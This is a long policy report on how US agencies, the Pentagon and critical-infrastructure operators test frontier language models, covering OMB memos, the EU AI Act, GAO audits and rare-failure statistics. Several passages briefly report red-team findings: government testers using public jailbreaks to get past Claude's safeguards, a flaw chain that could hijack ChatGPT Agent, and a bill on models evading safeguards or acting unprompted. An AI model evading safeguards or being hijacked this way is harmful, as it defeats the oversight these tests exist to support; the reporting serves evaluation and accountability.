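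The company that runs a plant usually bears the consequences of an accident, whatever its software supplier promised. In the US, penalties for breaking a mandatory grid reliability standard can exceed $1 million per violation per day, so an operator has little reason to take that risk just to save an analyst an hour.

### The guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partners set out four principles for organisations that want to use AI in OT:

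- Understand how AI fails, and train staff so that they can still run the plant without it.
- Consider whether the plant needs AI at all, or whether an established tool would do.
- Decide who is responsible for the system, and test it away from live equipment first.
- Keep people involved in critical decisions, and make sure the plant can return to ordinary automation or manual control.

The guidance's strongest warning is about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false information. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without human involvement, but they do not forbid it.

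The agencies also worry about false alarms. Suppose a plant has 200 pumps, of which two will fail this month. A model that catches both but wrongly flags 5% of the healthy pumps will produce about 12 alarms, ten of them false. Operators may soon start ignoring all the alarms. The agencies therefore want operators to know how a system's false alarms compare with the number of real events.

This is sound advice, but it is voluntary and doesn't set a failure rate that a model must meet. In the guidance's example of a system that predicts generator failures, false alarms should be "rare", but each operator has to decide how rare.

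### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets binding rules for high-risk AI. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

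Most known uses of language models in infrastructure would probably fall outside this definition. A European plant could use a tool like Neutron to search its documents without giving the tool a safety function. Genie would be harder to classify. It could endanger people by missing a conflict between two outages, but an engineer makes the final decision.

The duties for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment called the AI Omnibus came into force and delayed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

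The law firm Pinsent Masons says the delay gives officials more time to write standards and guidelines. The argument is reasonable, because a utility can't show that it meets a standard nobody has written, and CISA found that existing AI standards mostly concern ordinary IT rather than OT. But the Act generally exempts systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. A utility that installs a high-risk system in autumn 2027 may therefore avoid the duties for as long as it doesn't significantly change the design, and utilities often keep equipment for decades.

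## What testing did US government rules require before use?

US rules on testing AI before use have mostly applied to the federal government's own agencies, while the EU's AI Act also binds private companies. Since 2024 the White House has required agencies to test AI that is central to decisions about people's rights or safety. This requirement does not cover combat, intelligence or classified systems, which come under separate and less public policies.

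Most of the rules are memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) uses the term "intermediate instruments" for tools that turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow. Agencies must obey the memos, but members of the public can't use them to demand a test.

### M-24-10: test the system or stop using it

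Shalanda Young, President Biden's budget director, issued the first of these memos, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to test "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. The terms covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects on people. Agencies had to stop using any such system they had not tested by the deadline.

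M-24-10 required agencies to test AI in conditions as close as possible to real use. Agencies rarely have access to the inner workings of a commercial model, so the memo let them test from outside, by sending the model questions and checking its answers or by giving the vendor test cases to run. Suppose an immigration office wanted a chatbot to translate asylum interviews. It could have the chatbot translate 200 recorded interviews and pay professional interpreters to mark the errors. If they found four serious errors, the office would have to decide for itself whether that was too many, because M-24-10 offered no way to tell.

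Someone who had not helped develop the system then had to review the results. This reviewer could work for the same agency and had to read the documents but did not have to run new tests. Agencies also had to repeat the real-world test at least once a year and after any significant change.

Each agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer then had to tell OMB within 30 days and, where the law allowed, publish a summary. An agency that needed more time could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year.

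The testing rules did not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that was part of a national security system. Under federal law, these systems include those involved in intelligence, military command or weapons, and those that hold classified information, but generally not those used for routine administration such as payroll. The Pentagon as a whole was therefore not exempt. The rules almost certainly don't cover Maven, the military's targeting platform, but they probably do cover much of the office work on GenAI.mil. If a manager relied on GenAI.mil to decide which civilian employee to promote, the department would have to test that use.

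### The framework for national security

The Biden administration partly filled the gap on 24 October 2024 with a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work (Covington, *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2024). A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained the detailed rules. The framework created three categories of AI use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*: prohibited, high-impact, and affecting federal personnel.

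According to DataGuidance, agencies had to test AI "sufficiently in a realistic context" for high-impact uses and those affecting personnel. They also had to train operators to look for errors instead of trusting the machine. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that a chief AI officer could waive some or all of the safeguards in writing, but had to review and renew each waiver at least once a year.

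Claude arrived on classified networks within weeks after the framework, so a testing policy for national security already existed when the first frontier models were used there. Outsiders could not easily check whether agencies followed the policy, because agencies could keep the results of tests on classified networks secret.

It is less clear how long the framework lasted. In December 2025 OMB listed policies that govern AI in national security systems and didn't include it, but the list gave only examples, so the omission doesn't prove that the framework had lapsed. President Trump issued an executive order on AI in June 2026, and that month Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advised organisations to watch for guidance on carrying out NSPM 11, apparently a newer presidential memorandum on AI in national security. The 2024 framework is therefore good evidence of what agencies had to do when Claude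 arrived, but not two years later.

### A new deadline in April 2026

On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced memo M-24-10 with M-25-21. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new memo kept most of the old structure, including testing before deployment and the waiver process. It also merged the two earlier categories into one, "high-impact AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the change as a way to hold agencies accountable through their existing IT processes instead of new layers of approval.

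AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights, safety, access to important services, or critical infrastructure. OMB lists many uses that it presumes are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, hiring and promotion, and the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision, so an agency can't avoid the tests just by having an employee approve each output.

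M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices for high-impact AI. After that, they had to safely stop any use that didn't comply. The memo's testing requirement is weaker than the one it replaced. Under M-24-10, an agency was not supposed to use a system unless test results showed that it would bring the expected benefits at an acceptable risk. M-25-21 requires agencies to "develop pre-deployment testing" and write plans for reducing risks, but does not specify what a test must show. It also replaces the yearly real-world test with testing and periodic human review "where feasible".

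M-25-21 does make responsibility clearer. A named official must sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use, after seeing comments from a reviewer who did not work on the system. This signature is separate from an authorization to operate, which accepts the security risk, so an agency that follows the memo should have both.

The memo also exempts pilots if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer approves them. Young had encouraged agencies to use pilots as the last stage of testing, but with strong safeguards. OMB now asks agencies to apply the minimum practices during a pilot only "where practicable", and to let the people affected opt out where possible. The memo doesn't define "limited", and how agencies interpret it could matter a great deal because many federal AI projects have not got past the pilot stage.

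Chief AI officers can still waive the tests, but they cannot delegate that power. They are also responsible for promoting AI adoption in their agencies, so they are not ideal judges of whether testing would cause too much delay, though some may take both duties seriously.

The timing also favoured adoption. When the administration replaced M-24-10, it gave agencies until April 2026, 16 months after the old deadline, to document the full set of practices. The $1 chatbot offers began about eight months before the new deadline, so chatbots had spread widely by then. In the meantime, agencies still had to complete an impact assessment before deploying any high-impact use, as M-25-21 requires.

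### What the rules would require of the dam agency

The rules require these tests only when an agency puts AI to a high-impact use. General access doesn't count as one, so an agency can give every employee a chatbot without testing it for any specific use. Within minutes, an employee can make the use high-impact by relying on the chatbot for a serious decision. The safeguard works only if someone notices that change, and the VA's decision to leave its clinical chat tools off its high-impact list shows how an agency can miss a high-impact use.

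While inspectors at the invented dam agency use the model only to draft reports, the agency could reasonably argue that it bases its decisions on their own observations, not the draft. Once the model can move inspection dates, the use is very probably high-impact, since a missed inspection could endanger people downstream. M-25-21 also treats a change in function or purpose as a "significant modification" if it makes earlier evaluations misleading. The agency would then have to reassess the system, and its successful trial of drafting would not be enough. If it followed the memo, it would have evidence about the new use before the model moved any dates.

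OMB's definition covers a new version of the model only if the update "meaningfully alters" the AI's impact. The agency has to judge whether it does, and it may not know without running the tests again.

### Buying the models

On the same day, OMB published a second memo, M-25-22, about purchasing AI. In the memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Trump's budget director Russell Vought (2025) told agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI "in a timely and cost-effective manner". According to Mondaq's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, the memo ties testing to high-impact uses, exempts purchases for national security systems, and applies to requests for bids issued after 1 October 2025. GSA had announced the first $1 offers about two months before that date.

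The most useful purchasing advice on testing is in OMB memo M-25-21, reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo recommends that agencies keep testing what they buy in real-world conditions and check that vendors haven't trained a model on the test data, since such a model can score well without being able to do the job. But OMB only encourages these checks "where practicable", so agencies can skip them without breaking any rule.

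Agencies and vendors can find it hard to tell when during a purchase to assess risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). General-purpose models make this harder because an agency may sign the contract before it knows what its staff will use the model for.

### Truthfulness and political neutrality

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Vought explained how agencies should carry it out in M-26-04, dated 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set two standards for the language models that agencies buy:

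- *Truth-seeking* means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and admits uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality* means that it doesn't slant its answers towards a political position, unless the user asks it to or can readily see the instruction behind it.

The first standard helps somewhat with safety, because a model that admits uncertainty is easier to supervise than one that invents an answer. But neither standard tests whether a model can do a particular job. A model could give a balanced account of a tax dispute and still copy the wrong income figure from a taxpayer's file.

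M-26-04 also doesn't require agencies to run tests themselves. They must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, documentation such as a system card, user guides, and a way for staff to report bad outputs. If an agency wants more assurance, it can request the vendor's own results from tests of bias and accuracy. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although they should do so before extending them.

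From the day Vought signed the memo, every new request for bids had to include the terms, and agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. The memo has no formal waiver process, but it has several exceptions. The requirements do not apply to national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow them there where practicable. They also exclude models that an agency gets under a free, open-source licence. For those, he asked only for "due diligence" before use. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

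### The January 2026 defence strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on 9 January in a memo from Hegseth. The memo set the 30-day goal for new models and made meeting it "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. A developer that asks for another month of testing could therefore lose work to one that doesn't.

The other primary criterion in the memo is objectivity, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for it. He didn't set a similar criterion for reliability. He ordered officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Usage and mission impact became the main basis for future funding. Officials could count a model's failures as part of mission impact, but high usage doesn't show that a model works well.

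In a passage on taking a "wartime approach", Hegseth called on the department to eliminate "blockers". He listed data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, and then "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The word "other" suggests that he counted testing requirements among the obstacles, and this is the more natural reading because he repeatedly demands speed in the memo. But the wording is loose. "Blockers to data sharing" must mean things that prevent data sharing, so "blockers to test and evaluation" could mean whatever slows testers down, such as a shortage of test ranges. Even this milder reading gives testers a reason to finish quickly.

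The memo also created a "Barrier Removal Board" under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. It meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Unlike M-25-21, the memo doesn't require the board to assess the risk in writing, report each waiver or publish a summary.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a model does what its developers and users intend, but he did not define the term. He also gave no evidence for the comparison. Whether it holds depends on how much testing can reveal once a model is in use. Still, an official who has to choose between fielding a model on time and investigating odd behaviour knows that the secretary prefers fielding it on time.

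The strategy still called for testing, through "continuous field experimentation", in which troops try new tools and report back within days. A companion memo issued the same day tied money for rapid upgrades, starting with the 2028 budget, to "continuous test-and-evaluation practices", according to the law firm Holland & Knight, which also expected the Pentagon to keep its strict cybersecurity standards. The department was moving much of its testing from before deployment to after it. That can work well for a tool that drafts emails but is much riskier for one that helps choose targets.

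### What remained in place

The Barrier Removal Board can't waive an act of Congress, and federal law bars the Pentagon from putting a major weapon programme into full production until it has finished operational testing. But the law applies to programmes on the scale of a fighter aircraft, so it doesn't cover a chatbot subscription. Making Maven a programme of record did not by itself bring it under that law either.

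The Pentagon's detailed manual for testing AI in operation is department policy, so the board could waive it. The manual excluded generative AI from the start, so it had few requirements to waive for language models.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, also remained in force unless officials have since amended it. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Developers must test both kinds in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat them. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military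 need.

The strategy doesn't mention the directive, but it requires the Pentagon's AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memo. The board's power over non-statutory requirements might also cover the directive. Since the end of 2023, the law has required the department to tell Congress when it changes the directive, so lawmakers should learn of any formal amendment.

Even in full force, the directive would not reach most military uses of language models:

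- office work, logistics and the drafting of orders
- summaries of intelligence reports
- target recommendations in planning software, if a person decides what to attack
- cyber operations, which the directive excludes explicitly

Suppose a language model inside Maven ranks ten buildings as possible targets, an officer picks one, and a pilot drops a guided bomb on it. The directive may govern the bomb, but probably not the model that ranked the buildings, because planning software is not a weapon system. If a developer built the same model into a drone that chose its own targets, the directive would clearly apply. It could also apply to a model that suggests targets from inside a weapon's own control system, even if the operator chooses among them.

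The boundary made more sense when software mostly steered missiles or sorted images than it does when a model's recommendation can shape a strike that a person has only minutes to approve. One of the strategy's seven main projects, Agent Network, covers AI support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The directive would cover only some of that work, even if the same model did all of it.

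### Rules, promises and bills in December 2026

Several more documents on the government's use of AI had appeared by the end of 2026, but few added requirements to test a model before use.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Testing before use |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Binding on agencies | Required for high-impact uses, with waivers and exemptions |
| M-26-04 | Binding until December 2027 | Vendor documents, but no agency tests |
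| January defence strategy | Binding within the Pentagon | None specified for language models |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding unless amended or waived | Required for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| October contract templates | Binding policy, with adjustable wording | Vendor documents, as under M-26-04 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None by agencies |
| Senate bill on defence AI | Proposed | None, but companies would have to report problems |

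In October the Pentagon issued model contract terms for M-26-04, about seven months after the deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. The terms let the Pentagon act on a bad answer after someone has noticed it. When the department reports an output that appears untruthful or politically biased, the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk. Compliance is mandatory, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of a purchase.

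*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that in August the White House was working directly with AI companies on safety measures it had not published, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could find that a developer ignores its own safety procedures, but would not normally find out how the developer's model performs in a veterans' hospital or a command post.

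*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal from Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Kirsten Gillibrand. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to disclose their security practices and any "concerning" behaviour by their models, such as evading safeguards or acting without a prompt, and confirm at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate. They would also have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days.

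The bill would give the Pentagon information it could use to design better tests, but would not require it to run any. Which contracts count would also depend on how officials calculate their value. OpenAI's 2025 contract, for example, would count if officials used its ceiling, but not if they used the small sum the Pentagon initially committed.

Congress often adds smaller bills to the annual defence bill, which it nearly always passes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the 2027 version was still under negotiation on 1 December, and much of the argument about AI concerned chip exports to China. Members of the House were also reworking the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill that would expand safety incident reporting and could require audits when AI systems help to build new models. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January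 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

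## What testing was carried out?

Three 2026 reports by GAO, Congress's audit office, provide the best independent evidence on testing inside US agencies. GAO's auditors can question officials and read contracts that the public never sees. For one report, they picked cases from a classified list of more than 200 Pentagon AI activities. But most of the projects they examined don't use frontier models. Developers and government institutes ran most of the known tests of frontier models, but seldom in the settings where agencies would use them.

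### Thirteen purchases at four agencies

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, VA and GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials in charge. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the results don't necessarily apply to the rest of the government. The newest contract dates from about six months before the first $1 chatbot offer.

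Only four of the purchases involved generative AI:

- NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force provided across the Pentagon
- a tool that helped local communities write disaster plans, bought by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)
- a chatbot inside GSA's building maintenance software
- USAi, a GSA platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chat models

Of the ten purchases, only USAi clearly uses frontier models, since its suppliers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The other nine included airport face matching, software that detects seizures, and the part of Maven that analyses images.

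Officials at all four agencies and the Commerce Department told GAO they had trouble working out how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff at NIST, which is part of Commerce, said well-defined universal tests don't exist yet because AI services are varied and complex.

The way agencies acquired AI tools sometimes made testing harder. FEMA needed its planning tool quickly, so it used an existing contract that limited the terms it could add. As a result, it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve its planning features. GSA got its maintenance chatbot as an extra that the vendor offered and GSA hadn't requested. Testers normally check a product against the buyer's needs, which is hard when the buyer hasn't written them down.

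Officials didn't always record the weaknesses they found. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images had trouble telling different types of homes apart. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and FEMA renewed the service for another year. FEMA has since retired both this model and the planning tool.

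VA handled one case better. In January 2023, it dropped software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, before the software went into production, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. None of this software was a frontier model, but it would also make sense to check whether a frontier model does the job better than what an agency already has.

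Maven's managers told GAO that the Pentagon first funded the project without well-defined requirements, to get new capabilities as fast as possible, and then couldn't hold vendors to account. The managers later used small contracts to try out several vendors' products before making larger purchases, and began adding performance requirements. These trials were of image analysis, so they provide little evidence of how anyone tested the language models that Maven's users have today.

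### The office that oversees operational testing

In May 2025, about three weeks before the Pentagon announced its first contract with OpenAI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth cut the number of posts to 30. He said the office had redundant functions that the law didn't require, and estimated that the changes would save $300 million a year.

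The office has since recovered slightly. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) reports that the office had 45 authorised civilian posts in January 2026, a little over a third of the original number. The office was still analysing its workload in June.

In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO they feared that the armed services could use fast-track routes to avoid tests required by law.

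The services run their own tests, so the other 95 or so programmes did not necessarily go untested, but no independent office checked those tests. A separate review, described in MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, found that the policies for fast-track programmes largely left out practices that leading companies use, such as involving testers early and collecting users' feedback throughout development.

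DOT&E's whole oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. GAO did not identify any such weapon reaching troops. In August, a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) cited the audit and called his decision "costly and reckless".

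All of these figures concern weapons in general, and DOT&E would not normally oversee a chatbot subscription. The cuts matter for frontier models mainly because the Pentagon had left generative AI out of its test manual, pending a method for testing it. The reorganisation closed the DOT&E directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, which was a natural place to develop that method. The office's cyber assessment team fell from ten posts to five but then recovered to nine. DOT&E is therefore probably better prepared to check whether an attacker can break into an AI system than whether the system gives correct answers.

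### Ten defence AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, looked at how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* explains that GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one project each. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, so the survey covered fewer than 3% of them.

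Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. This could be a good sign, because a team has to look for risks to find them. The other four projects may have been safer, or their teams may not have looked as hard.

Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles. Some projects were at an early stage, so not every gap was a failure. In an NPR article republished by KJZZ, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the principles come from a 2021 memo that is not a binding instruction.

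Many of these projects probably don't use frontier models. They included weapons that recognise targets or see through camouflage, which normally rely on models trained on images. At least one project involved agentic AI and is the most likely to use a frontier model, because developers usually build agents around language models. The survey totals don't show which answers were about that project. They are evidence of how the Pentagon manages AI in general, but they don't show how often any of the ten systems made mistakes.

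The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such teams, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. By April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

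The department's council on responsible AI also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including writing guidance on generative AI. During that break, the Pentagon signed its contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during the break that more collaboration could have helped to solve. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October.

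### Tests of the models themselves

Several organisations have tested frontier models that the government uses, or closely related models. The organisations differ widely in what they tested and how much they published.

| Test | What the testers examined | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's tests for USAi | Models, on a common set of tests | A short description, without scores |
| CAISI and UK AISI | Mostly models alone, sometimes with tools | Detailed results for some models |
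| Developers' system cards | Models, sometimes with the developer's own tools | Results that the developer chose to publish |
| Pentagon medical exercise | Three models in two simulated medical jobs | The total number of problems found |
| Energy Department nuclear tests | Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons | Very little |
| Security checks on ChatGPT for GenAI.mil | The system around the model | A general description |

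GSA officials told GAO that they tested the performance of leading models and tracked the results over time. They also tested the reliability of several AI products before awarding USAi contracts lasting more than one year. One purpose was to find out whether new versions justified their often much higher prices.

Repeating the tests is valuable because vendors often change their models. But GSA opened USAi to agencies in August 2025, so agencies may already be using a model before it is tested for a multi-year contract. A general set of tests also can't cover every job that agencies give a model. For example, if an agency used USAi to draft letters explaining why it had refused someone a benefit, a high score for summarising reports wouldn't show whether the letters gave the right reason. GSA officials said that high-impact uses need more testing and continued monitoring.

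CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British governments' testing bodies, have tested models before release since 2024. On 19 November 2024 they published joint results for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twelve days earlier, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon had announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use models from the same family. The two bodies had therefore done substantial testing on a closely related model by the time Claude entered classified networks.

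The institutes examined whether Claude could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. In most cases, they got past Claude's built-in safeguards. That finding is useful to an agency, but the institutes did not test how accurately Claude would summarise an intelligence report inside Palantir's software.

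CAISI has also tested a model with tools. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer it was using for that session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the flaws in the version already public.

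Both institutes depend largely on developers' cooperation, and the White House's memos on AI do not require agencies to wait for the institutes' results. GAO reports that CAISI intends to work with agencies on security evaluations and to develop methods that others can use. This could eventually help agencies test models in their own settings, but few have the specialists they would need. Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed said they had too little access to technical experts.

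### What developers published

A developer's system card is often the most detailed public account of a frontier model's behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish one when they release a major model. Their cards report the model's results on tests of, for example, dangerous knowledge, hacking and deception, and often include outside testers' findings. Agencies can read them for free before signing a contract.

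But companies sometimes publish model cards late. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without one, and the Pentagon announced its contract with the company five days later. xAI published the card in August. The company may have shared test results with the Pentagon privately, and Pentagon staff did not get Grok on GenAI.mil until a year later, so there was time to test it before use. Even so, the public could not have checked what xAI knew about the model when the Pentagon chose it.

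The government may also use a different version from the one described in the card. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. It said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models and refused less often when working with classified information. An intelligence analyst may need that, since an ordinary chatbot might decline to discuss a document marked secret. But Anthropic changed the behaviour deliberately, so the card for the commercial version can't fully describe the model the analyst uses.

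### Defence trials of language models

The Pentagon has tried language models on military work since at least 2023, when it tested five of them during an exercise on data classified up to the secret level. Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer told Bloomberg that one model had answered a request for information in ten minutes, a job that could take staff hours or days. He called the test highly successful, but his example was about speed rather than accuracy.

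A later trial came closer to testing models in a real job. In January 2025 the Pentagon's AI office announced the results of a red-team exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. More than 200 participants, including clinicians and health analysts, tested three well-known language models on two possible uses in military medicine: summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. They reported more than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases.

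A strength of the exercise is that the participants understood the work. But 800 problems is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers they examined. It would be two problems for every five answers if they checked 2,000, but one for every hundred if they checked 80,000. The Pentagon's announcement also didn't name the models, so a hospital couldn't have used it to choose between them.

The US has also tested models in secret. In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, began testing Claude in a top-secret environment to see whether it could reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons. The public knows about this testing because Anthropic disclosed it. The detailed findings have not been published, for good reason.

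### Safeguards for high-impact uses

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the required safeguards for high-impact AI or stop using it. It is unclear how many uses met the deadline and how many relied on waivers. The 2025 inventory of federal AI includes questions about safeguards such as testing and impact assessments, but it covers the period before the deadline and relies on agencies' own answers.

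Under the first White House memo, agencies listed 227 uses that could affect people's rights or safety, and the budget office gave about 200 of them extensions of up to a year. Most of these uses were evidently not ready by the original deadline of December 2024. Agencies may still have tested some of them, because a use might have lacked only one of several safeguards.

Some agencies still had gaps shortly before the new deadline. In January 2026 *Wired* reported on the inventory entry for Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration officers use to identify people. Immigration and Customs Enforcement listed the app as both high-impact and deployed. It also said that its plans for monitoring the app were still in progress and that it had yet to identify the possible impacts, although the rules require an impact assessment before deployment. The app does not use a frontier model,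 but the same rules apply to frontier models.

Even a 100% compliance rate would leave out uses that an agency had misclassified, as VA did with its clinical chat tools.

### Missing tests and unpublished ones

In a few cases there is direct evidence that agencies lacked important information about a model's behaviour. VA's inspectors, who had access to the department's staff and records, found that the department had no error rate for clinical notes written with its chat tools. FEMA's officials told GAO that their contract didn't allow them to require further testing. These accounts are much stronger evidence than the lack of a public report, because they come from people who were in a position to know.

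The Pentagon has not published an error rate for the language models used in Maven. Officials may have measured one under the White House's 2024 rules on testing for national security uses and kept the results classified, partly because a list of a targeting system's weaknesses would be very useful to an enemy.

There is some reason to doubt that the testing was thorough. Officials have publicised how many people use Maven, how many pages it processes and how many targets it helped strike, but not the error rate of its language models. If that rate were low, they could have announced it without revealing which mistakes the models made.

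## What could the available test methods show about behaviour?

Suppose the Pentagon did test the language models in Maven and found no serious mistakes. The more answers the testers checked, the more reassuring that result would be. A model that gets one answer in 10,000 badly wrong has a 95% chance of making no such mistake on a 500-question test.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a model fails on a share *p* of its tasks, its chance of completing *n* test tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once that chance falls to 5%, a tester who has seen no failures can rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence. The number of clean trials this takes is

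*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

or roughly 3/*p* when failures are rare. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Engineers use the same reasoning to certify mechanical and electrical equipment, according to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024).

The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release. If it also replaced its model every 30 days, testers would have to finish all their trials of each model in that time.

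| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials a day over 30 days | Failures at that rate in 30 million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 100,000 | 30 |

The figure of 30 million prompts is an assumption, since the department has said only that GenAI.mil users sent tens of millions in five months. Many of the 3,000 failures in the third row would be harmless, because people mostly use the portal for office work.

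Checking the answers to 30,000 prompts takes far more work than running them. If an expert needs five minutes for each answer, checking 1,000 a day would keep more than ten people busy full-time, weekends included. They would finish after 30 days, just as the next version arrived. They couldn't simply add last month's failure-free trials to this month's, because a new version can be worse than the old one. If the model failed once, they would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to rule out the same failure rate.

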